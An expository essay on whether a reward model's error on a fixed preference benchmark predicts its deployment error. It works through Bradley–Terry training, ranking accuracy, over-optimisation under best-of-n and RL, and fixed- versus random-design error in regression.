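# Does a reward model's error on a fixed test set predict its error in deployment?

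## Reward models, benchmark error and deployment error

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Companies that build chatbots need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and people could not grade every response a language model produces during training.

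Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers use RLHF for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

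Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled comparisons. They then apply it to prompts outside that set, and to responses they keep because it scored them highly. Its error on the test set is therefore a different quantity from its error in deployment, and may be much smaller.

### From one comparison to a loss

Suppose a language model writes two responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" Response A recommends cold water and blotting. Response B recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the jumper. An annotator reads both and picks A. The record of this choice, "A over B for this prompt", is a preference label. It doesn't show how much better A was, or why.

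The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and say that at some point in training A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. To compare those scores with the annotator's choice, developers need a rule that turns scores into a probability. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

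$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 0.69. The loss for the comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the annotator actually made. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

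The loss here is 0.37. If the annotator had picked B, it would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset, which is equivalent to making the observed labels as probable as possible. A comparison that the current scores get badly wrong has a large effect on the parameter update, while one they get right by a wide margin has almost none.

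The loss contains only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, so labels of this kind can't show whether the answer about the jumper is better than an answer about income tax. The Bradley–Terry model is also an assumption about people, namely that each response has one underlying strength and that disagreement is noise around it. Lambert calls this a useful approximation, which seems about right.

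### Ranking accuracy

The loss is awkward to read, so developers mostly report ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the highest score. Take four invented comparisons:

| Prompt | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Ranked correctly | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine on a wool jumper | 1.2 | 0.4 | yes | 0.37 |
| Tides explained to a child | 0.3 | 0.9 | no | 1.04 |
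| A search pattern for dates | 2.1 | 2.0 | yes | 0.64 |
| A note of condolence | −0.5 | −1.9 | yes | 0.22 |

Three of the four pairs are ranked correctly, so ranking accuracy is 75%. The size of the margin doesn't affect this figure. Swapping the two scores for the date pattern would lower accuracy to 50% but raise the average loss only from 0.57 to 0.59.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines the measure in a way that allows several rejected responses per prompt, with a comparison counted as correct only if the preferred response outscores all of them. If someone added a third jumper response, also worse than A, and the reward model gave it 1.5, the first row would change from right to wrong. The number of responses also changes the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two responses and 25% with the four that *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin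 and colleagues, 2025) uses for most prompts. Much of the measure's appeal is practical because, as Shang and colleagues note, it requires only labels, which annotators can supply without anyone knowing the true reward of any response.

### What developers do with the scores

The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. There are two main ways to apply the scores to the policy.

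In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n = 16$, the policy generates sixteen answers about the jumper and the user sees one. The policy's parameters do not change.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy's parameters. The developer samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy so that responses with above-average scores become more probable and the rest become less probable. The developer then repeats the process with the updated policy. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are common algorithms of this type.

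Either way, the policy that users meet is no longer the policy at the start, and researchers need a measure of how far it has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$, it is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of the log of how much more probable each response has become:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

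The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the new policy only writes responses from a set to which the old one gave a total probability of one eighth, and writes them in the same relative proportions. Each response in the set is then eight times as probable as before, so the divergence is $\log 8$, or about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes the divergence for best-of-n directly, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives 1.8 nats for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, and only about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, their largest run. Policy-gradient training increases the divergence much faster. In their experiments, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when training did not penalize it.

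Developers often restrain the policy by subtracting from the reward a penalty for its divergence from $\pi_0$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) models this restraint as a fixed limit, maximizing the average learned reward over policies whose divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most $K$.

KL divergence measures optimisation well within one method but poorly across methods, so comparing best-of-n at 5 nats with PPO at 5 nats means very little. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

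### The two errors

Let $S$ be a benchmark of $m$ labelled comparisons $(x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-)$. The benchmark error of a reward model $r$ is the share it gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Err}_S(r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\, r(x_i,y_i^-) \ge r(x_i,y_i^+) \,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is one minus ranking accuracy, with ties counted as mistakes.

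For deployment, let $Q$ be the distribution of comparisons that arise in use: a prompt as it really comes in, responses as the system really produces them, and the label that a judge would give if somebody asked. Deployment error is the expected share of mistakes under that distribution:

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-) \sim Q}\; \mathbb{1}\big[\, r(x,y^-) \ge r(x,y^+) \,\big].$$

Anyone with the benchmark can compute the first quantity in an afternoon. The second involves labels that mostly do not exist.

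The answer depends a great deal on $Q$. In the mildest case, $Q$ is the benchmark's own source, $D$, and the benchmark's makers collect another batch of data using the same supply of prompts, response writers, annotators and instructions. Hardly anyone deploys a reward model on such data, but if benchmark error didn't predict the error even here, there would be little point in asking about harder cases.

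More often, the prompts or the response writers differ. The benchmark may contain general questions in English while customers ask about tax law in Portuguese, or the responses in deployment may come from a newer language model that writes longer answers. $Q$ then differs from $D$ but does not depend on the reward model, so somebody could in principle collect a sample from $Q$ before the reward model existed.

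Optimisation against the reward model removes that possibility, because it makes $Q$ depend on $r$. For example, a policy might write one kind of bad response once in a hundred tries, and the reward model might wildly overrate it. If users get a single random response, the flaw affects 1% of them. Under best-of-100, the pool contains at least one such response 63% of the time, and a bad response is then always selected. Selection alone makes the rare flaw the typical output, since the policy and the reward model are unchanged. Strong enough selection can lower true quality while the learned score keeps rising, which is known as over-optimisation. A second reward model with a different flaw would select different responses, so two reward models tested on the same benchmark can have different deployment distributions.

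### The gap in two terms

Adding and subtracting the error on the benchmark's source splits the gap:

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(r) - \mathrm{Err}_S(r) = \underbrace{\big(\mathrm{Err}_D(r) - \mathrm{Err}_S(r)\big)}_{\text{sampling and reuse}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathrm{Err}_Q(r) - \mathrm{Err}_D(r)\big)}_{\text{change of distribution}}.$$

The sampling-and-reuse term exists because $S$ is one finite draw from $D$. Part of it is chance in which comparisons ended up in the benchmark. The rest comes from reusing the benchmark. A developer who tries fifty reward models and keeps the top scorer has partly selected for luck on those particular comparisons. The change-of-distribution term would remain even if the benchmark were infinitely large and had never been used to choose a model.

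Suppose benchmark error is 10%, error on a fresh sample from the same source would be 12%, and deployment error is 25%. Of the 15-point gap between benchmark and deployment error, 2 points come from sampling and reuse of the benchmark and 13 from distribution change, so tripling the size of the benchmark would do little to narrow the gap. Either term can be negative. For example, a reward model given only easy prompts in deployment would have a lower error there than on the benchmark.

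The split follows Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and studied why accuracy fell on the new ones. Their version has three terms because they compared two finite test sets, each with its own sampling error. The third term is also needed here when someone estimates deployment error from a finite number of new labels. They warn that although the split is mathematically exact, it is unclear how to tell the terms apart for a single model, because nobody has a precise description of the distribution behind a real dataset. The same difficulty applies to reward models.

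The same algebra works for any error that is an average over cases. This is useful for optimised responses, where researchers often measure the gap between the learned reward and the true reward instead of counting misranked pairs.

### Three questions that people run together

"Does the benchmark predict deployment?" can mean at least three things, and a benchmark may pass on one and fail on another.

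The question may be about level, meaning whether 10% error on the benchmark implies roughly 10% error in deployment, or about ranking, meaning whether the reward model with the best benchmark score also has the lowest deployment error. If three reward models have benchmark accuracies of 90, 85 and 80% and deployment accuracies of 70, 65 and 60%, the benchmark ranks them correctly but overstates each one's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The image classifiers came close to this pattern. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new test sets dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points for one benchmark and 11 to 14 for the other, but the order of the models was almost unchanged. The original benchmark scores were therefore a good basis for choosing a classifier, but not for estimating its error rate on new data.

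Most developers care about something else again, the quality of the policy that comes out. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, keep this apart from reward-model error and call the loss in policy quality regret. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy. If the trained policy $\pi$ has moved a KL distance $\lambda$ from the start, its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')},$$

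where $\pi'$ ranges over the policies within the same distance. Zero means that no policy in reach was better, and one means that none was worse.

A reward model's error may not predict regret, because some mistakes affect the policy more than others. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that a wrong score on a response the policy almost never writes has almost no effect on policy-gradient training. Yet that mistake lowers ranking accuracy as much as any other. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models, both language models that write out their judgements, that did about equally well on the usual benchmarks. It trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but with one of the reward models, the policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. A single pair proves only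 that this can happen. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder mismatch from a production-style training effort. Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, generally tracked reward-model quality, but a higher score did not reliably give a better chat policy.

### Why experiments use a gold reward

Answering all three questions requires knowing the true preference on responses that nobody has labelled. This is hardest to obtain for optimised responses, because each training run produces new ones at every stage. Human labels are expensive, and Gao and colleagues add that the effects are small and that fitting a curve takes many measurements.

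"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The paper trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. It could then optimise a policy against a smaller model and measure the gold score at any point without human labelling. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the paper shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy average zero.

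Other studies have chosen the gold model differently. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of a "true" and an imperfect reward. Shang and colleagues used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as gold and excluded it from the set of reward models they trained with.

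*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses "gold reward" in a theoretical sense, to mean the human preference itself, which nobody observes. In an experiment, the gold reward is a stand-in chosen by the researchers, usually a language model with a scoring layer, built much like the models under test. It is more consistent than a crowd of annotators, but if it shares a bias with those models, such as favouring long answers, the experiment will count the shared mistake as a success. A gap between learned and gold reward is therefore good evidence that optimisation can open such a gap, but weaker evidence of how wide it would be with people as the judges.

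## Fixed-design and random-design error in regression

Linear regression is a good place to start because the error on old inputs and the error on new inputs both have exact formulas, so the gap between them does too. Reward models differ in that they are far larger and learn from comparisons instead of numbers. The term "fixed design" also comes from linear regression, and it is easy to confuse with a fixed test set.

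Suppose annotators rate responses out of ten, and a developer wants to predict the ratings from $p$ measured features of each response, such as its length or the number of sources it cites. In regression notation, $x$ is the list of features and $y$ is the rating, so the letters no longer stand for prompt and response. The developer has $n$ training cases from a single source, with

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

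Here $f(x)$ is the average rating for responses with features $x$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, such as disagreement between annotators. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) assumes that the noise is independent of $x$. This is restrictive, since annotators probably disagree more about some kinds of response than others.

### Three prediction errors

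The developer fits a function $\hat f$ to the training cases. Its training error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels used to fit it. This underestimates its error on new labels because $\hat f$ partly fits the noise in the training labels. Rosset and Tibshirani define three errors that use new labels instead.

In the Fixed-X setting, the training inputs are not random (an experimenter may have chosen them), and the developer makes predictions at exactly those inputs. With $\tilde y_i$ for a new label at input $x_i$, the error is

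$$\mathrm{ErrF} = \mathbb{E}_{Y,\tilde Y}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde y_i - \hat f(x_i)\big)^2\right].$$

The Same-X setting treats the training inputs $X$ as a random draw but still makes predictions at those inputs:

$$\mathrm{ErrS} = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y,\tilde Y}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\tilde y_i - \hat f(x_i)\big)^2\right].$$

In the Random-X setting, the test case $(x_0, y_0)$ is a new draw from the same source, with a new input as well as a new label:

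$$\mathrm{ErrR} = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y,x_0,y_0}\big(y_0 - \hat f(x_0)\big)^2.$$

In the example, ErrF is the error when other annotators rate the same responses that the developer trained on, and ErrR is the error on new responses. ErrS is ErrF averaged over the possible training sets. In estimating prediction error, Rosset and Tibshirani treat ErrF and ErrS as basically the same and consider the change to new inputs the important one.

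Fixed-design error is sometimes the right target. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives the examples of designed experiments and of data recorded so coarsely that different people share the same $x$. But a reward model in deployment seldom scores the same responses it was trained on.

### Excess bias and excess variance

A squared prediction error has three sources. The new label contains noise, the method may be wrong on average at that input (bias), and its prediction varies with the noise in the training labels (variance). For the Same-X setting this gives

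$$\mathrm{ErrS} = \sigma^2 + B + V,$$

where $B$ is the average squared bias at a training input and $V$ the average variance there. Rosset and Tibshirani write the Random-X error as the same three terms plus two corrections:

$$B^+ = \mathbb{E}_{X,x_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_0)\mid X,x_0]-f(x_0)\big)^2 - \mathbb{E}_{X}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_1)\mid X]-f(x_1)\big)^2,$$

$$V^+ = \mathbb{E}_{X,x_0}\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x_0)\mid X,x_0\big) - \mathbb{E}_{X}\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x_1)\mid X\big).$$

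They call these the excess bias and the excess variance. Each is the value at a new input minus the value at a training input, so

$$\mathrm{ErrR} - \mathrm{ErrS} = B^+ + V^+.$$

The identity follows from algebra alone and holds for any fitting method. *Fixed and Random Covariance Regression Analyses* (2025) derives a version for models that predict covariances. For least squares, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that neither of the identity's two terms can be negative.

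A small example shows why this is true of the variance. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to two training cases whose inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 or 3 with equal probability. The fitted slope has variance $\sigma^2/S$, where $S = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so the prediction at an input $x$ has variance $x^2\sigma^2/S$. Averaged over the two training inputs, this is always $\sigma^2/2$, because their squares sum to $S$. For a new input $x_0$ drawn from the same distribution, the average of $x_0^2$ is 5, so the average variance is $5\sigma^2/S$, which still depends on the training inputs.

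| Training inputs | Probability | $S$ | Variance at training inputs | Variance at a new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.50σ² | 2.50σ² |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 10 | 0.50σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 3 and 3 | 1/4 | 18 | 0.50σ² | 0.28σ² |
| Average | | | 0.50σ² | 0.94σ² |

The excess variance is therefore $0.44\sigma^2$. Since $S$ is in the denominator, an unlucky draw of inputs costs far more than a lucky draw saves. With $p$ features, the matrix $X^\top X$ takes the place of $S$, and the same inequality in matrix form gives

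$$V + V^+ = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[X^\top X\big]\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n} = V.$$

The guarantee applies only to the average over training sets. If both training inputs happen to be 3, the fitted line is more accurate at new inputs than at the training inputs. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) gives the general formula for a correct linear model. For a particular set of training inputs, the error at new inputs minus the error at the training inputs is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) - p\big)$, where $\hat\Sigma$ describes the spread of the inputs in the sample and $\Sigma$ describes their spread in the population. This difference can be positive or negative.

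The proof for the bias uses noiseless labels. We fit one line to a set of $n$ inputs and another to a second set of $n$ inputs from the same distribution. Least squares gives the second line the smallest squared error any line can have on the second set, so the first line does at least as badly there. Because the two sets have the same size and distribution, each line has the same average error on its own set. The first line's average error on the second set is therefore at least as large as its average error on its own set, which means $B^+ \ge 0$. If $f$ is linear, both lines fit perfectly and $B^+ = 0$.

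### Gaussian inputs

The size of the gap is easiest to see when the linear model is correct, has no intercept, and has Gaussian inputs with mean zero. There is then no bias of any kind, and the errors depend only on $\sigma^2$, $p$ and $n$:

$$\text{training error} = \sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{p}{n}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ErrS} = \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ErrR} = \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big).$$

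The training error is below $\sigma^2$ because the $p$ free coefficients absorb $p$ of the $n$ dimensions of the noise. With new labels at the old inputs, the error is $\sigma^2$ plus $\sigma^2p/n$, because the coefficients were fitted to noise that the new labels don't share. With new inputs, the second term becomes $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$ for Gaussian data, because the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. The matrix $\Sigma$ cancels, so correlation between the features doesn't affect the error. The formula for ErrR requires $n > p+1$.

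With 50 features, the errors as multiples of $\sigma^2$ are:

| Training cases | Training error | Fixed-design error | Random-design error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 6.56 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.053 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 cases divides the gap between training error and fixed-design error by ten, and the gap between fixed-design and random-design error by almost 200. The second gap shrinks faster because the excess variance is roughly $\sigma^2(p/n)^2$ once $n$ is much larger than $p$. The developer could ignore the distinction with 1,000 cases, but with 60 the random-design error is more than three times the fixed-design error.

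The formula is fairly robust to the distribution of the inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the same limit holds for large $n$ and $p$ if each input is a linear mixture of independent components. They also simulated least squares with 100 cases and 50 correlated features, 5,000 times for each setting. The Gaussian formula for the excess variance was very accurate for Gaussian inputs and for inputs confined to a finite range, but considerably too low for heavy-tailed inputs, where a few cases lie very far from the rest.

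### When new inputs have the lower error

Ridge regression is a counterexample to the claim that error on new inputs is always higher on average. It adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors, where $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients, and this pulls the coefficients towards zero. The argument about variance fails with this penalty. The argument about bias still works, because the penalty is the same on average for both fits and cancels, so $B^+$ is never negative.

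In the one-feature example, the ridge slope is $\sum x_iy_i/(S+\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is huge, this is close to $\sum x_iy_i/\lambda$, with variance $\sigma^2S/\lambda^2$. $S$ is now in the numerator instead of the denominator, so large training inputs make the slope more variable, and Same-X error evaluates the predictions at those same inputs. The average variance of the predictions is $\sigma^2\mathbb{E}[S^2]/(n\lambda^2)$ at the training inputs and $\sigma^2(\mathbb{E}[S])^2/(n\lambda^2)$ at a new one. The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the variance is lower at the new input. With inputs of 1 or 3, the ratio of the variance at a new input to the variance at the training inputs is 100/132, or about 0.76.

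Rosset and Tibshirani prove the general version, in which the ratio of the two variances tends to

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big[\mathbb{E}(X^\top X)\,\mathbb{E}(X^\top X)\big]}{\mathrm{tr}\big[\mathbb{E}(X^\top X X^\top X)\big]} \le 1$$

as $\lambda$ grows. They checked it with 300 cases, 100 Gaussian features and labels that were pure noise. The variance was lower at new inputs once $\lambda$ exceeded about 250, and the ratio approached its theoretical limit of 0.748. Since there was no signal to miss, there was no bias either, and the whole random-design error was lower than the fixed-design error. This is a rather artificial case. Both variances go to zero as $\lambda$ grows, so the advantage is tiny in absolute terms, and with a real signal a penalty that heavy would usually cause a lot of bias.

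Models that fit their training labels exactly are a more relevant exception. The largest reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments had far more parameters than labels, and such a model may be able to reproduce every label. If it does, its fixed-design error must be $2\sigma^2$, as Curth points out, because its prediction at $x_i$ is the old label, and the difference between the old label and a new one contains two independent noise terms, each with variance $\sigma^2$. This holds however well or badly the model predicts between the training inputs.

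Random-design error, unlike fixed-design error, distinguishes between models that fit the training data exactly. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) note in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that some of these models come ever closer to the true $f$ at new inputs as $n$ grows. The random-design error of such models falls towards $\sigma^2$, while their fixed-design error stays at $2\sigma^2$. In the paper's illustration with 100 cases and up to 300 features, the best predictor on new inputs had more features than cases.

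Fixed-design error can also be lower than random-design error. Curth simulated a predictor that copies the label of the nearest training case, using 100 cases with five features. With noise-free labels, the predictor had no error at the training inputs, since each case is its own nearest neighbour, but it made errors at new inputs. For large, flexible models, then, fixed-design error is a poor guide to performance on new inputs, and it isn't clear in advance which of the two errors will be higher.

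### What a wrong model adds

So far the Gaussian formulas have assumed that the truth is linear. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random Design Analysis of Ridge Regression*, study what happens when it isn't. Let $\beta$ now be the best linear rule for the source, the one with the smallest expected squared error, and define its approximation error as

$$\mathrm{approx}(x) = f(x) - \langle\beta,x\rangle.$$

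They then ask how much worse the fitted rule is than this best linear rule.

In a fixed design, the expected excess error of least squares over the best line is $\sigma^2p/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $p$ the number of coefficients and $n$ the sample size. This holds even if the true relationship is not linear. The best line for a fixed set of inputs is the least-squares line through the true values at those inputs, so only noise in the labels can make the fitted line miss it. In a random design, the sample may contain too many inputs of one kind. If the true relationship is not linear, the fitted line then misses the best line for the whole population, even if the labels have no noise.

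In the earlier example with two training cases and inputs of 1 or 3, let the truth be $f(x) = x^2$ with no noise. The best line through the origin has a slope of 2.8 and a mean squared error of 1.8. If both training inputs are 1, the fitted slope is 1, so the line predicts 3 at an input of 3, where the truth is 9, and its mean squared error on new inputs is 18. If both are 3, the slope is 3 and the error is 2. Only a sample with one of each gives the best slope. The average error on new inputs is 5.9, so random variation in the training inputs adds 4.1 to the unavoidable 1.8. The average error at the training inputs is only 0.9, because the line fits perfectly when both inputs are the same. In Rosset and Tibshirani's terms, the bias $B$ is 0.9 and the excess bias $B^+$ is 5.0. The excess bias also exceeded the ordinary bias in their simulations with a nonlinear truth.

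Hsu and colleagues bound the cost for larger samples. Leaving out constants and terms that shrink faster than $1/n$, the fitted rule's error above that of the best linear rule is at most of order

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}x\,\mathrm{approx}(x)\rVert^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2p}{n},$$

where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. The second term is the familiar cost of noise. The first is specific to random design, and it is largest when the linear rule is most wrong at inputs far from the typical ones. In the example it comes to about $0.65/n$ once $n$ is large. Hsu and colleagues also show that this bound is tight up to constants, provided that no input is too extreme compared with the average and that $n$ exceeds a multiple of $p\log p$.

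For reward models, the wrong-model case is surely the normal one, since the Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people choose. More training data from the same source would reduce the first term, but not the 1.8 that remains even with the best line.

### What Mallows' Cp and cross-validation estimate

A developer who knows only the training error can try to correct it. Statisticians call the gap between prediction error and training error the optimism of the fit. For a fixed design it equals

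$$\mathrm{OptF} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big),$$

which measures how strongly each label pulls its own prediction towards itself. For least squares the sum comes to $\sigma^2p$. Adding the optimism to the training error gives Mallows' Cp, which Colin Mallows published in 1973:

$$C_p = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2p}{n},$$

where RSS is the sum of squared training errors. Cp estimates fixed-design error. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) describes the target of this approach as one in which no case is ever new. In the Gaussian example with 50 features and 100 cases, Cp averages $1.50\sigma^2$ while the error on new inputs is $2.02\sigma^2$.

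This can affect the choice of model as well as the estimate of its error. Cp understates the random-design error by about $0.01\sigma^2$ for a correct model with 10 features and $0.52\sigma^2$ for a correct model with 50, so it is biased towards the larger model. Rosset and Tibshirani propose a corrected version, RCp, which adds the Gaussian formula for $V^+$. RCp does well if the linear model is correct, but it has no term for excess bias. When they simulated a nonlinear truth, its mean squared error as an estimate of ErrR was up to ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation.

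Cross-validation needs no such formula. The developer splits the data into parts, fits the model to all but one of them, measures its error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The test inputs are always outside the data used for that fit, so the result estimates random-design error. More exactly, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, it estimates the average error of the method over training sets slightly smaller than the real one, which usually makes it a little too high. In the Gaussian example the true value is $2.02\sigma^2$. Leaving out one case at a time gives $2.04\sigma^2$ on average, and leaving out ten at a time gives $2.28\sigma^2$. (Bates and colleagues remark that cross-validation typically comes out too low, but that can't be right in this example.)

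Cross-validation estimates the average error of the method, but a developer usually wants to know the error of the one model about to be deployed. Bates and colleagues prove that cross-validation gives little information about that model's error. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, once the inputs are given, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals (the differences between the labels and the fitted values). The model's true error depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. An estimate from a second dataset with the same inputs and different labels would therefore be just as informative about the first model. Cp has the same limitation. The distinction between the two errors matters little when $n$ is very large compared with $p$.

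Cross-validation can also look more precise than it is. Each case is used for both training and testing, so the errors from different parts of the data are correlated, and the usual margin of error doesn't account for this. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier with 90 cases and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%.

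### Two meanings of "fixed"

In statistics, a fixed design is one in which the test inputs are the same as the training inputs. To run a fixed-design test of a reward model, a developer would have to ask new annotators to label the comparisons the model was trained on. A held-out benchmark consists of other comparisons, so it is not a fixed design, even if it never changes.

A held-out benchmark estimates random-design error. Suppose a developer finishes a reward model $r$ without using the benchmark $S$, whose makers drew it at random from a source $D$. Averaged over all the benchmarks they might have drawn, $\mathrm{Err}_S(r)$ equals $\mathrm{Err}_D(r)$. Unlike cross-validation, a held-out benchmark estimates the error of this particular model, as long as nobody retrains the model afterwards. The source $D$ can differ from the source of the training data, but Rosset and Tibshirani's formulas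 for the gap between fixed-design and random-design error then no longer apply.

If benchmark comparisons and their labels leak into the training data, the test error moves towards the training error. In the Gaussian example with 100 cases, the training error was $0.50\sigma^2$ and the error on new inputs was $2.02\sigma^2$.

Random-design error also assumes that the new input $x_0$ comes from the same distribution as the training inputs. Cp, RCp and cross-validation therefore give no information by themselves about another population, and neither does a larger benchmark. The line with slope 2.8 has a mean squared error of 1.8 when the inputs are 1 and 3. A million more test cases at those inputs would not reveal that the line predicts 28 at an input of 10, where the true value is 100.

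## How preference data determine a fitted reward, and where they leave it uncertain

Fitting a simple reward model to preference labels is a regression, like the earlier examples with numerical ratings, and its uncertainty follows similar formulas. The labels determine some parts of the reward precisely but barely constrain others. A benchmark from the same source as the training data mostly tests the parts that the labels determine well.

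### Logistic regression on feature differences

Let $x$ and $y$ stand for a prompt and a response again, and let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of $p$ numbers that describe the response. In a language model, these are usually the internal activations just before the final layer. A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle.$$

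Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse RLHF with a reward of this form. They hold the features fixed and fit only the coefficients $\theta$, although developers usually train the earlier layers as well. For a comparison of responses A and B, let $z = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

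$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma(\langle \theta, z\rangle).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with no intercept and the difference between the two responses' features as input.

Suppose the features of an answer about the jumper are its number of steps and its number of warnings. Answer A has three steps and two warnings, and answer B has five steps and no warnings, so $z = (-2, 2)$. With coefficients of 0.1 for steps and 0.5 for warnings, the score difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability is 0.69, as before. Comparing an answer that has ten steps and seven warnings with one that has twelve steps and five warnings gives the same $z$, so it has the same effect on the fit.

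### What comparisons cannot identify

Suppose a third feature is 1 if the prompt is about laundry and 0 otherwise. Both answers to a prompt have the same value for this feature, so the difference is always zero and every coefficient fits the labels equally well. The feature's contribution to the score is the constant per prompt that cancels out of the loss. This constant doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, where all the candidates answer the same prompt, but it matters to a developer who withholds every answer that scores below some threshold, because the labels don't determine where a given prompt's scores lie relative to that threshold. Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend to comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would fix the constant if annotators could make sense of them.

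A more harmful gap arises when a feature could differ between two responses but never did in training. If annotators saw only formal answers, their preferences do not determine the coefficient for formality. In deployment, two answers to the same prompt may well differ in formality, and the undetermined coefficient then affects which one scores higher. A benchmark of only formal answers cannot reveal the problem.

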